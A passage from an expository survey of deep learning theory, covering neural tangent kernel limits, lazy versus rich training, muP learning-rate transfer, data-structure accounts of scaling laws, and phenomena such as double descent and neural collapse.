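| 6 | 64.11 | 66.03 | 83.75 | 76.73 |
| 11 | 69.48 | 65.90 | 82.92 | 77.43 |
| 21 | 75.57 | 64.09 | 83.30 | 77.08 |

The best kernel was about 10 points more accurate than any earlier method with a fixed kernel, and about 6 points less accurate than the best network. Arora and colleagues concluded that finite width has advantages that the kernel theory cannot explain. Their figures also suggest that the theory misses the effect of depth. Going from 3 to 21 layers raised the plain network's accuracy by almost 16 points but did nothing for its kernel. (The three-layer plain network never fitted its training data completely, which may exaggerate the contrast.)

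*Is deeper better?* (2020) gives a case in which choosing an architecture by its kernel's performance would give the wrong answer. At very small learning rates, where the test error approached that of the kernel, a network with seven hidden layers did better than one with a single hidden layer. When each network was trained at its best learning rate, the shallow one did better.

A better kernel might remove a gap of 6 points, so Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared how quickly error falls as the training set grows. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in artificial images resembling CIFAR-10, and fitted the test error with a power law, n^(−β), where n is the number of training images. The exponent β was 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for the kernel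 calculated from the finite network's starting gradients, so the kernels fall further behind as the dataset grows. Halving the error would take about 10 times as much data for the network, 26 times for the infinite-width kernel and 42 times for the finite network's starting kernel.

All of these networks used the scaling under which the theorem holds, so with enough width they had to become equivalent to the kernel. With 4,000 training images, widening the network at first improved its accuracy, then lowered it toward the kernel's. The theorem correctly described the limit, but the most accurate networks were far from that limit. Vyas and colleagues point out that the equivalence requires a width much larger than the number of training examples, but in practice the training set is nearly always much larger than the width.

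They also tracked the kernel during training. For the first 140 batches, about half a pass through the data, it was nearly constant, and the network behaved like its linearization. After that, the test error achievable with the kernel fell at a steady rate on a logarithmic scale for as long as they measured it. Earlier researchers had thought that the kernel changes quickly for a few passes and then slows down.

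A kernel taken from the fully trained network and fitted to the same data performed about as well as the network itself. In that sense a trained network still resembles a kernel method, but with a kernel learned from the data. The network's advantage depends on this kernel continuing to improve as the data increase, so kernels taken from networks trained on a fixed number of images had exponents of only about 0.10. These experiments cover two simple image tasks with two classes each, and Vyas and colleagues don't claim that the result holds for every dataset and architecture.

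### Lazy and rich training

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed that the kernels of these networks stay fixed because of the scale of the output, not the networks' great width. They took a model whose output started at zero and multiplied that output by a factor α. When α is large, a tiny movement of the parameters is enough to fit the data, so the gradients stay almost constant and the model behaves like its linearization. This is called lazy training, as opposed to rich training, in which the parameters move far enough for the internal representations to adapt to the data.

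The small network above shows that a network doesn't have to be wide to be lazy. With two hidden units, a factor of 1/2 in place of 1/√m, and α = 1, fitting the same example more than doubles the kernel. With α = 100, the kernel grows by 0.02 percent, exactly as in the network with 10,000 units. The usual 1/√m scaling is equivalent to averaging over the units and setting α to √m, so widening such a network automatically makes it lazier.

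Chizat and colleagues give a criterion for when any model will be lazy. Write h for the model's outputs, y for the correct answers, Dh for the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters and D²h for the second derivatives. Training with squared loss is lazy if

‖h(θ₀) − y‖ × ‖D²h(θ₀)‖ / ‖Dh(θ₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1. The first factor is the distance that the outputs have to travel, and the second is how much the gradients change along the way. Multiplying the outputs by α multiplies the numerator of the second factor by α and the denominator by α², so the whole expression shrinks as 1/α.

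Chizat and colleagues tested whether lazy training helps a network by raising α from 1 to 10 million in VGG-11, a standard image classifier. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell substantially, then levelled off. In a second experiment, they widened two networks and trained each both lazily and non-lazily.

| Network | Training accuracy, lazy (%) | Test accuracy, lazy (%) | Test accuracy, standard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
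| VGG-11 | 61.0 | 61.7 | 89.7 |
| ResNet | 55.0 | 56.7 | 91.0 |

The lazy networks did worse than older methods with hand-designed or random features, which reach 82 to 84 percent accuracy. They also failed to fit their training images, because some components of the linearized problem are extremely slow to learn, so part of the gap is a failure of optimization. Arora and colleagues avoided that problem by solving the kernel equations directly, so their gap of about 6 points is a better estimate of the accuracy lost to lazy training on this dataset.

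The performance gap can be much larger when only a few features of the input matter. Chizat and colleagues trained networks to imitate a network with three hidden units, on 100-dimensional inputs. Under the 1/√m scaling, test error rose as the networks got wider. When they divided by m instead, the error stayed close to zero. A rich network can turn its units towards the three directions that matter. According to *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* (2022), the kernel cannot adapt to such low-dimensional structure and does no better than a method that fits polynomials.

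### Another infinite limit

Dividing by m also gives an infinite-width limit. In the small network, with the learning rate raised to compensate, the increasing weights grow by 106 percent and the kernel by 124 percent at any width. Several groups had studied this limit in networks with one hidden layer. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended it to deep networks as part of a general classification.

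Yang and Hu considered every rule, or parametrization, that sets three things for each layer as powers of the width: a multiplier on the weights, the size of the starting weights and the learning rate. Under some of these rules, training blows up or never changes the function. They proved that each of the others leads either to a fixed kernel or to learned features. The standard parametrization leads to a fixed kernel, so an ordinary network would stop learning features if it were made infinitely wide. They proposed another, the maximal update parametrization or μP, in which every layer learns features as fast as it can without becoming unstable. They found that its infinite-width limit was a good model of feature learning in experiments on word representations and on learning from a few examples.

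μP also tells engineers how to adjust the learning rate when they widen a network. A hidden unit adds up signals from all the units in the layer before. At the start the weights are random, so many of the signals cancel, and the sum grows only as the square root of the width. The changes made by training don't cancel, because gradient descent chooses them to push in a common direction. With an optimizer such as Adam, whose steps are about the same size for large and small gradients, their combined effect grows in proportion to the width. The learning rate for hidden layers should therefore fall in proportion to 1/width. If 0.01 works best at a width of 256, the rule recommends about 0.0006 at a width of 4,096.

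Results were encouraging when researchers trained transformers of different widths on text from Wikipedia. The best learning rate fell as standard networks got wider, but under μP, the setting to tune is the constant that multiplies the power of width, and its best value stayed nearly the same. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) cites a successful test of the method on a transformer with 6.7 billion parameters and a later study of models with up to 10 billion.

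### Why learning rates transfer

Yang and Hu's theorem describes networks of infinite width, so it doesn't imply that the best learning rate has stopped changing at the widths engineers use. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) fills part of this gap by proving that, for networks without nonlinearities, the best learning rate under μP approaches a positive constant as width grows. Under the standard parametrization, it falls towards zero.

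Transfer is useful only if the best settings converge quickly as width grows. Suppose the best learning rate at width m were 0.01 × (1 + 100/m). A search at width 256 would find a value 39 percent too high for a very wide network. If the correction were 10,000/m instead, the value would be about 40 times the right one, even though the wide-network limit is the same. Simon and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 which found that, under μP, a few statistics that largely determine the best settings stabilize at modest widths. They regard this as a step towards an explanation.

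Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, question the original explanation more directly. In large-scale experiments, they found that where transfer is most valuable, such as in language models, the assumptions behind μP hold only briefly at the start of training. For the rest of the run, weight decay keeps the changes in internal representations similar across widths. They conclude that μP mainly acts as a warmup, a period of reduced learning rates at the start of training, and that an adjusted warmup schedule can largely replace it. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also describes recent evidence that μP works mostly in early training, and that transfer over longer runs requires adjusting weight decay.

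These findings weaken what had been the best practical evidence for infinite-width theory. The rule made a correct and useful prediction, but apparently not for the reason given in its derivation, at least after early training. The findings may also explain why Simon and Chan heard such different accounts from engineers. A team that tuned its warmup and weight decay by experiment could get much of the benefit of μP without using it.

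### A detour, a first approximation or the wrong limit

The kernel theory is arguably a detour, because it solved training by removing what makes deep networks worth using. Its representations never adapt, it needs far more data, and it can favour the wrong depth. The proofs that gradient descent succeeds depend on the parameters barely moving, so we can conclude little from them about networks whose parameters move a long way.

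Defenders can answer that the kernel is a first approximation that still reveals something about real networks. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) calls it one of the most successful tools for analysing training and generalization. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) reports that the kernel at the start of training can rank tasks by how hard they will be for a deep network, based on how well each task aligns with the kernel. The linearization also describes the first half-pass through the data well. In physics, however, theorists can usually add successive corrections to a first approximation. Some have tried this by letting the kernel change while holding its higher-order counterparts fixed, but Vyas and colleagues found that those change significantly too. The kernel is a reasonable starting point for describing early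 training, but the evidence that corrections could extend it to the end of training is poor.

The most convincing lesson is that theorists took the wrong limit. Yang and Hu also assumed infinite width and were as rigorous as their predecessors, yet their networks learn features. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) proves convergence to a global minimum under μP, so convergence proofs do not require a fixed kernel either. Simon and colleagues also conclude that the kernel limit is not the right one to study.

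But the better limit is harder to use, because the kernel itself depends on the whole course of training and theorists can no longer write the trained function as a short formula. Real networks also may not be close to any infinite limit. Simon and colleagues use the name Discretization Hypothesis for the common belief that a finite network approximates an infinite one, much as a weather model on a coarse grid approximates one on a fine grid. On this view, a finite network saves money but usually performs worse. Vyas and colleagues found an exception in the kernel limit, where widening their networks eventually made them perform worse. Nobody has proved the hypothesis for the rich limit or even stated it precisely.

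The history suggests that a theory can more safely assume infinite width than leave out feature learning. The proofs are equally valid in both limits, so theorists learned this by measuring how real networks changed as the networks approached each limit.

### Where networks are close to lazy

Some networks in practical use do nearly satisfy the kernel theory's assumptions. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a new task, is nearly linear in the parameters. The criterion of Chizat and colleagues suggests that this is because a pretrained model's outputs are often already close to the desired ones. The outputs then need to change only a little, so the parameters can stay near their starting values.

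Data attribution also uses the kernel. K(x, x′) measures how much training on x′ changes the output on x, so a large value means the training example x′ likely influenced that output. In the two-parameter example, K(5, 2) is 110 and K(5, 1) is 30, so a training example at x = 2 affects the output at x = 5 much more than one at x = 1 with the same error. For a large model the result is approximate, because the kernel changes during training and researchers have to choose when to measure it.

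In both uses, researchers calculate the kernel from a network that has already learned its features. The theory can describe what a little more training would do, or which examples mattered, but it takes the features as given.

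## Whether the theory must include a theory of natural data

The features that the kernel theory takes as given depend on the training data. A network trained on photographs learns different features from one trained on text, and the random-label experiment showed that generalization depends on the data too. Some researchers therefore think theorists have been studying networks when they should have been studying data. The oldest argument for this view comes from the no-free-lunch theorems.

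### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, giving eight kinds. Suppose a learner has tasted six kinds and has to predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possible combinations of tasty and not tasty for those two. Whatever the learner predicts, it will be right about both kinds in one case, one kind in two cases, and neither in the last. If the four cases are equally likely, every learner has an expected accuracy of 50 percent on the untasted kinds.

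David Wolpert proved general versions of this result in the 1990s and concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On his reading, engineers' usual practice of testing models on held-out data and keeping the best one has no more formal justification than keeping the worst.

The theorems treat a learner as a fixed rule that turns training data into predictions, and they count only errors on inputs outside the training set. Their most important assumption is that every possible labelling of the inputs has the same weight. Under that assumption, nobody could learn anything about the other two bowls from the six that were tasted. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to believe that the world is like this. Some unequal weightings lead to the same result, but only if they keep a similar symmetry.

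Equal weighting also means that patternless data dominate the average. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Fewer than one in 1,000 of all 1,000-bit strings have a program shorter than 990 bits, because there are far fewer programs that short than there are strings. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that patternless data are extremely uncommon in practice, that real problems share significant structure, and that the inductive biases of neural networks suit that structure.

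Without the equal weighting, a weaker claim still holds: every learner of this kind does badly on some problem that another learner does well on. A network's success on photographs and text therefore requires both structure in the data and an inductive bias that matches it. The theorems do not show what that structure is. They also do not imply that the data matter more than the learner, since a learner that predicts "tasty" whatever it has seen cannot exploit any structure.

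### Three accounts of the structure

One account is that natural data vary in far fewer ways than their format allows. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, but if photographs differ in only d independent ways that matter for the task, they lie on a d-dimensional surface within that larger space. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, use this idea to derive a scaling exponent. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces, and covering the surface with pieces of width s takes about s^(−d) of them. A smooth function departs from a flat piece by about s², so the squared error is about s⁴. If the number of pieces is proportional to the number of parameters N, the loss falls as

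N^(−4/d)

The same exponent applies to the reducible cross-entropy loss, which is the loss above its lowest possible value. With d = 20, the exponent is 0.2, so halving the reducible loss takes 2⁵ = 32 times as many parameters.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) also traces the exponents for model size and dataset size to this dimension. When the researchers merged the classes of an image dataset into broader ones, the exponent for dataset size stayed the same. They took this as a sign that networks may mostly learn the shape of the input data rather than anything specific to the labels.

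A second account is that data have a hierarchical structure, as when words form phrases and phrases form sentences. The random hierarchy model, which Francesco Cagnetta and co-workers published in 2024, is a toy grammar that generates artificial data of this kind. An even smaller grammar, with only the symbols A and B, shows why the hierarchy matters. At each step, every A becomes AA with probability 64 percent, AB or BA with probability 16 percent each, and BB with probability 4 percent. The rules for B are the same with A and B swapped. Three steps turn one symbol into a string of eight.

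Each symbol matches the one it came from 80 percent of the time. Correlation in the table is the share of cases in which two symbols in the final string agree minus the share in which they differ. An estimate from D examples has random noise of about 1/√D, so a correlation of size r can be detected with about 1/r² examples.

| Closest shared ancestor | Correlation | Examples needed to detect it |
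|---|---|---|
| One step back | 0.36 | 8 |
| Two steps back | 0.13 | 60 |
| Three steps back | 0.047 | 460 |

Each step back doubles the typical distance between the symbols and reduces the correlation to 36 percent of its previous value, so the correlation falls as a power of distance. With few examples, a learner can detect only the correlation between close neighbours, but this already reveals something about the hidden level, since the pair AA came from a hidden A 94 percent of the time. The learner can then look for patterns among the hidden symbols. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier work with toy grammars, correlations between short strings and later tokens could be enough to recover the whole hierarchy. Kernel methods and shallow networks could not learn even simple grammars.

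In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a third account, in which a network's knowledge consists of many separate skills, or "quanta", and the frequencies with which they are needed follow a power law. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.2. If a network learns the most common skills first and can learn a number of skills proportional to N, the total frequency of the skills it lacks falls as N^(−0.2). Theorists have since proved versions of this account for simplified models, such as associative memories.

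That exponent is the same as for 20-dimensional data, although this account involves no smooth surface. Researchers therefore have to measure the dimension, the correlations or the frequencies independently of the loss curve to test any of these accounts.

### Testing the dimension rule

Sharma and Kaplan measured the dimension from the distances between data points. In d dimensions, the chance that a point's second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as its nearest is 2^(−d), which is 25 percent on a flat sheet and 0.1 percent in ten dimensions. They applied this method to the activity in a trained network's last hidden layer because they define the surface by what matters for the task.

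| Data | Measured dimension d | 4/d | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial function of 3 inputs | 2.98 | 1.34 | 1.21 |
| Artificial function of 6 inputs | 5.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | about 8 | 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Text | at least 90 | at most 0.044 | 0.076 |

The rule works well for the artificial functions. Sharma and Kaplan also confirmed a less obvious consequence in their networks. If the correct answer is a sum of separate functions, a network can learn each one in a separate part of itself, so the exponent should depend on the largest of their dimensions instead of the total. The agreement on CIFAR-10 is only suggestive, because the figures come from two other studies that used different networks, and the exponent is for the error rate. Sharma and Kaplan's own simple image networks also fitted the rule quite well, though even the smallest showed signs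 of overfitting.

For text, the exponent does not equal 4/d. An exponent of 0.076 would require a dimension of about 53, far below the measured 90, and the measurement method usually underestimates dimensions above 20. Sharma and Kaplan point out that 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent, because a function with special structure is easier to learn than a generic one. But a lower limit of 0.044 rules out very little. The measured dimension also depended on which text they compared. It was about 7 within a single passage of 1,024 tokens, so one number may not describe the data.

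Another weakness of the comparison is that the rule applies to the reducible loss, but 0.076 comes from a power law with no constant term for the irreducible loss. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues includes that term, and its exponent for model size, 0.34, would imply a dimension of about 12. The two fits used different models and text, but the gap is large enough to show that a theory of exponents must specify how to measure them.

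### Exponents from the statistics of language

Cagnetta and colleagues tried to derive the exponent for dataset size from two properties of the text. One is how quickly correlations between tokens weaken with the distance n between them, which they describe as n^(−β). (This β is not the one in the scaling-law formula.) The other is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict from a longer stretch of preceding text. With n previous tokens known, the remaining uncertainty falls towards its floor as n^(−γ).

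1. With D training tokens, the noise in an estimated correlation is about D^(−1/2). A model can detect correlations only up to the distance at which n^(−β) equals this noise, which is n = D^(1/(2β)).
2. If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, its reducible loss comes from ignoring the text beyond it, and is proportional to n^(−γ).
3. Putting the distance from the first step into the second gives a reducible loss proportional to D^(−γ/(2β)).

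They measured both properties in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | β | γ | Predicted exponent γ/(2β) | Fall in reducible loss with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 35% |
| WikiText | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 28% |

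For TinyStories, ten times the data should let a model use a context 3.7 times as long.

To test the prediction, Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on increasing amounts of each text. They estimated the exponent from the losses and compared its 95 percent confidence interval with the predicted range. The interval and the range overlapped for fits to as many as 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories, and to all eight points on WikiText.

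A single exponent could match by luck, so their second test is more convincing. They plotted a separate loss curve for each context length n, from a few tokens to many. These curves look quite different, but the theory implies that they should coincide when the amount of data is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ. The rescaled curves did coincide on both texts. The fit generally worsened when the researchers moved β or γ well away from the measured values, although the curves for a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories lined up better with a β of 0.6 to 0.7. The assumption in the second step also held where they could check it. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the loss from making poor use of the available text shrank faster than the predicted overall rate.

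No constant in this prediction comes from fitting a curve of loss against data, so it is closer to a derived scaling law than anything Hoffmann's or OpenAI's team used. But there are too many possible contexts to count, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of their best-trained models at different context lengths. Other architectures, including the non-transformer Mamba, gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. Still, forecasting the exponent for a new collection of text requires first training at least one good model on it.

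The range of the test is also narrow. The useful context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas leading models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000. On WikiText the correlations follow one power law up to a distance of about 32 tokens and a different one beyond it, and the prediction uses only the first. Rescaling the whole loss also assumes that its floor is negligible, which cannot remain true as the loss approaches that floor. The theory covers the exponent for data but not for model size, and it does not predict the loss itself. Simon and colleagues count the theory as recent progress towards predicting exponents.

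### Whole learning curves from measured statistics

For kernel regression, theorists can predict the loss as well as its exponent. The prediction requires the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions. For real data, theorists had to calculate these numerically from a very large table of kernel values. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) replaces that calculation with a formula that uses the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how strongly each pair of input numbers varies together.

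They use this matrix to find independent directions in which the data vary, each with its own variance. The patterns are polynomials in these directions. Each pattern's eigenvalue is the product of the variances it involves, multiplied by a factor that depends on the kernel and the polynomial's degree. Suppose one direction has a variance of 0.1 and another 0.002, and the kernel's factor is 1 for every degree.

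| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Linear in the strong direction | 0.1 |
| Quadratic in the strong direction | 0.01 |
| Linear in the weak direction | 0.002 |
| Product of the two directions | 0.0002 |

Kernel regression needs fewer examples to learn patterns with larger eigenvalues. It therefore learns a curved relationship in the strong direction before a straight one in the weak direction, so "simple functions first" is accurate only if simplicity is defined relative to the data.

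Karkada and colleagues proved the formula for data that follow a bell curve in every direction, in two limiting cases. Photographs do not follow such a distribution exactly, but the formula gave accurate learning curves on ImageNet, on photographs of house numbers and on CIFAR-5m, a much larger relative of CIFAR-10. It did worse on simpler data, such as handwritten digits and tabular data, because their distributions are less like a bell curve. The formula also fails for kernels that are too narrow and, with some kernels, for data that vary in too few directions. To predict the error on a real task, they also needed labelled examples to measure how much of each polynomial the correct answers contain.

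Surprisingly, the formula also predicts which polynomials a feature-learning network will learn faster, even though these kernels cannot learn features. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer networks in the rich regime to reproduce one polynomial at a time. Training time was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the eigenvalue, so a polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took about ten times as long. The theory does not derive this relationship, and single polynomials are much simpler than real tasks.

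Data statistics may also explain what the learned features look like. Simon and colleagues cite studies, including a 2026 paper by Karkada and others, in which the geometry of a network's internal representations arises from correlations in its data. For example, suppose two months appear together in text more often the closer they are in the calendar, counting December as next to January. A network that gives similar representations to words that occur together would then arrange the months in a circle. Simon and colleagues suggest that similarities between networks might ultimately come from structure their datasets share.

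### Data first, learning first or both

A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* argues for studying the data first. Theorists have built sophisticated mathematics for the learning process but have struggled to connect it to the leading language models. The commenter concludes that the missing complexity is probably in the data, and adds that we would be less sure of this if the mathematics were worse. The commenter compares this to neuroscience, where knowing how a single neuron works helps to show how much of a brain's complexity must come from the way neurons are organized. The commenter also cites the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that a language model can generalize to a new task only if the task shares structure with its training data.

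Chan, who wrote the review, replies that theorists already had sophisticated mathematics in 2016, and it was even less relevant to real networks. He concludes that a second failure tells us little, especially since the random-label experiment had already shown that a theory of generalization must refer to the task. In response to the no-free-lunch argument, he says that generalization must also reflect the learner's inductive bias, because a rock cannot generalize from any amount of data. He also asks why a theory of data should do better if theories of learning have been of so little use.

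Chan is right about the theorems, and the results of Cagnetta and colleagues support him. Their two texts have different exponents for the same architecture, so a theory of learning alone could not have predicted them. But the same text would also have different exponents for different learners. Cagnetta and colleagues expect kernel methods and shallow networks to learn much more slowly than their formula predicts, because they cannot quickly make use of a long context. Convolutional networks treat every position alike, which lets them learn some toy grammars faster than transformers do.

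Some of the best results in the field concern only the learning process, though few people explicitly argue for studying it alone. The edge of stability appears with both photographs and text, and the rules for transferring learning rates to wider networks do not involve the data. Even power laws in the loss may not always come from the data. Cagnetta and colleagues cite experiments in which power laws appeared although the data, such as random walks on graphs, had no explicit power-law structure. A theory of optimization can therefore explain a lot without a theory of data, but a theory of what networks learn, or of how fast their errors fall, cannot.

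Simon and colleagues include both kinds of theory in learning mechanics. They want a small set of statistics that can predict what a model learns, and they ask whether different models, or different stages of training, need different sets. Work so far suggests that different models do. A covariance matrix is enough to describe the inputs for certain kernels, while the theory for transformers uses correlations over distance and the value of longer contexts. A theorist would therefore have to know something about the learner to decide which of these to measure.

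Neither set of statistics would account for the commenter's example of what a theory of data should explain. People can see that writing Ruby is more like writing Python than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to work this out from the three tasks' loss functions alone. The exponents β and γ predict how quickly a model improves on one body of text, but two tasks could have the same exponents and require entirely different knowledge.

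## Which observations a theory must explain

A theory that predicts learning curves but not which tasks share knowledge may be incomplete, or it may have a narrower aim. To judge it, researchers need some agreement about what a theory has to explain, and they have been publishing lists of such requirements for three decades.

### From Breiman's questions to ten open directions

In *Reflections After Refereeing Papers for NIPS*, Breiman (1995) listed four questions about neural networks that he considered largely unanswered. They concerned overfitting, poor minima, a network's effective number of parameters, and when to stop training. He also thought the field needed far fewer theorems and much more "scientific inquiry and engineering".

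*The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Berner, Grohs and colleagues, 2021) gives seven questions that classical learning theory had not answered, and *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats them as a numbered list. The table pairs these questions with the closest of the ten open directions in the 2026 paper by Simon and colleagues.

| Question | Breiman | Berner and colleagues | Simon and colleagues | State of the answer |
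|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why don't large networks overfit? | Yes | Yes | Does training minimize some measure of complexity? | Partial answers, no consensus |
| What is the effective number of parameters? | Yes | No | Part of the same question | Raw counts fail, no agreed substitute |
| Why does training avoid poor minima? | Yes | Yes | How does curvature matter, and what makes a good optimizer? | Proofs for simplified networks |
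| When should training stop? | Yes | No | No | Dropped |
| What does depth contribute? | No | Yes | Which models of deep, nonlinear learning can theorists solve? | Answered for one class of functions |
| Why do networks cope with high-dimensional inputs? | No | Yes | What would a theory of natural data look like? | Partial answers |
| Which features do networks learn? | No | Yes | How should theorists define a feature? | Open beyond simple tasks |
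| Which details of the architecture matter? | No | Yes | Do finite networks approximate infinite ones, and can theory eliminate hyperparameters? | Partial answers, mostly about width |
| Why do networks rival specialized numerical methods in science? | No | Yes | No | Dropped |
| What sets the exponents of scaling laws? | No | No | Yes | Predicted for two small text collections |
| In what sense do different networks learn similar representations? | No | No | Yes | Depends on the measure of similarity |

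Most questions in the older lists are about why something works, while those in the 2026 list are more often about finding a definition, a number or a solvable model. Adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail, are an important omission from all three lists. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) includes such examples because they are a serious obstacle to using networks in practice.

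Theorists have not answered any of these questions unconditionally. The same textbook says that most of the questions it raises have positive answers under certain assumptions, which often don't hold in practice. Depth is a good example. A table of a function with eight inputs, each taking ten values, needs 10⁸ entries, and every further input multiplies that number by ten. But if the function combines the inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, seven functions of two inputs are enough, and their tables have only 700 entries in total. *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* (2019) reports a proof that deep networks can exploit this structure, with no such guarantee for shallow ones. The proof shows that a good deep network exists, but not that training will find it or that recognizing a cat has this structure.

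Theorists have also announced answers too early. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) claimed to explain why networks don't overfit. It argued that a deep network near a flat minimum trains like a linear model, so on suitable data its test loss may rise without an increase in classification errors. Six years later, *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (2024) still described Breiman's questions about overfitting and poor minima as strikingly relevant. The 2019 paper said a satisfactory theory was emerging, much as Simon and colleagues do now.

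Progress on Breiman's second question has mainly consisted of ruling out the obvious answer. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024) finds that the number of parameters is a poor guide to how many examples a network can fit, which also depends on the data and on nearly every part of the training method.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied overfitting by training networks on functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of 128 inputs. After training on 64 inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions still fit the data, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the rest. Mingard and colleagues varied the spread of the starting weights, which changed how strongly the networks were biased towards functions with short descriptions. Networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors when the target function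 was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

Even the network with the weaker preference was biased toward simplicity. With random weights, it computed the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as an average function. But the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, and this bias was too weak to offset that growth. Saying that networks prefer simple functions is therefore an incomplete explanation, because the preference must also be strong enough. Mingard and colleagues add that they are asking why large networks generalize at all, whereas engineers usually want to know how to improve a network that already generalizes.

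### Double descent, lottery tickets and neural collapse

Several famous effects are missing from these lists, including double descent, in which test error peaks and then falls again as a network grows. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, credit Belkin and colleagues with naming it in 2019, though others had noticed it earlier.

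Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are 100 training examples, the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and the target values include random noise with a variance of 1. The table gives the average squared error on new examples caused by fitting this noise. When several solutions fit the training data exactly, the calculation uses the one with the smallest weights, which gradient descent finds when started from zero.

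| Parameters | 20 | 50 | 90 | 98 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error from noise | 0.25 | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

When a model has about as many parameters as training examples, essentially only one solution fits the data, and it needs very large weights to reproduce the noise. Many solutions fit when the model has 1,000 parameters, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly across all the parameters.

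The peak depends on training with little regularization. If the signal in this example is as strong as the noise, a well-chosen penalty on large weights reduces the total avoidable error at 98 parameters to about 0.6. Engineers normally use some regularization, even if they only stop training early. Jeffares and van der Schaar suggest that this may be why double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models and vision transformers.

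The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019, holds that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller network that could match its accuracy if trained alone for at most as long. To find such a "ticket", researchers train the full network, remove the less important connections, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and train again. Later experiments and proofs support the hypothesis, according to Jeffares and van der Schaar, but the procedure is sensitive to hyperparameters.

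Finding a ticket this way also saves no computation, because researchers have to train the large network first. Searching for one directly is impractical, since there are 17 trillion ways to keep ten connections out of just 100. Researchers have made little progress on finding tickets before training, and Frankle himself said in 2023 that he no longer thought people should research them.

Neural collapse is a pattern in the last hidden layer of a classifier. In 2020 Papyan and colleagues found that by the end of training, this layer represents all examples of a class in nearly the same way. Simon and colleagues describe how the class averages form a regular simplex, in which every point is equally far from every other. The simplex is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. Measured from the centre, the class averages are 120 degrees apart with three classes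 and about 96 degrees apart with ten.

Theorists later showed that this arrangement minimizes the cross-entropy loss with a small amount of weight decay. The cross-entropy loss falls as the network separates the classes, and weight decay limits the size of the weights, so spreading the classes evenly gives the lowest combined loss. Researchers have also found that the classes become better separated from layer to layer, often at a regular rate.

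### Whether to explain edge cases

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that double descent, grokking and lottery tickets are edge cases, surprising effects that engineers rarely encounter. Grokking mostly occurs on small algorithmic datasets and weakens as the dataset grows. Researchers have produced it on other kinds of data by greatly enlarging the initial weights. Yet the three papers that introduced these effects had 7,272 citations in total by June 2025, and 149 papers at NeurIPS 2024 mentioned at least one of the effects by name.

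Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to keep studying these effects and use them to test and refine broad theories, such as theories of how error changes with model size. They object to narrow explanations that are fitted to a single effect after the fact and predict nothing else.

To show how easy it is to produce such an explanation, they rounded every parameter in a network to the nearest whole number and counted how many were prime. Averaged over ten random starts, the count closely tracked test performance in one standard example each of double descent and grokking. They also supplied a mock theory in which hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data favour prime-valued weights.

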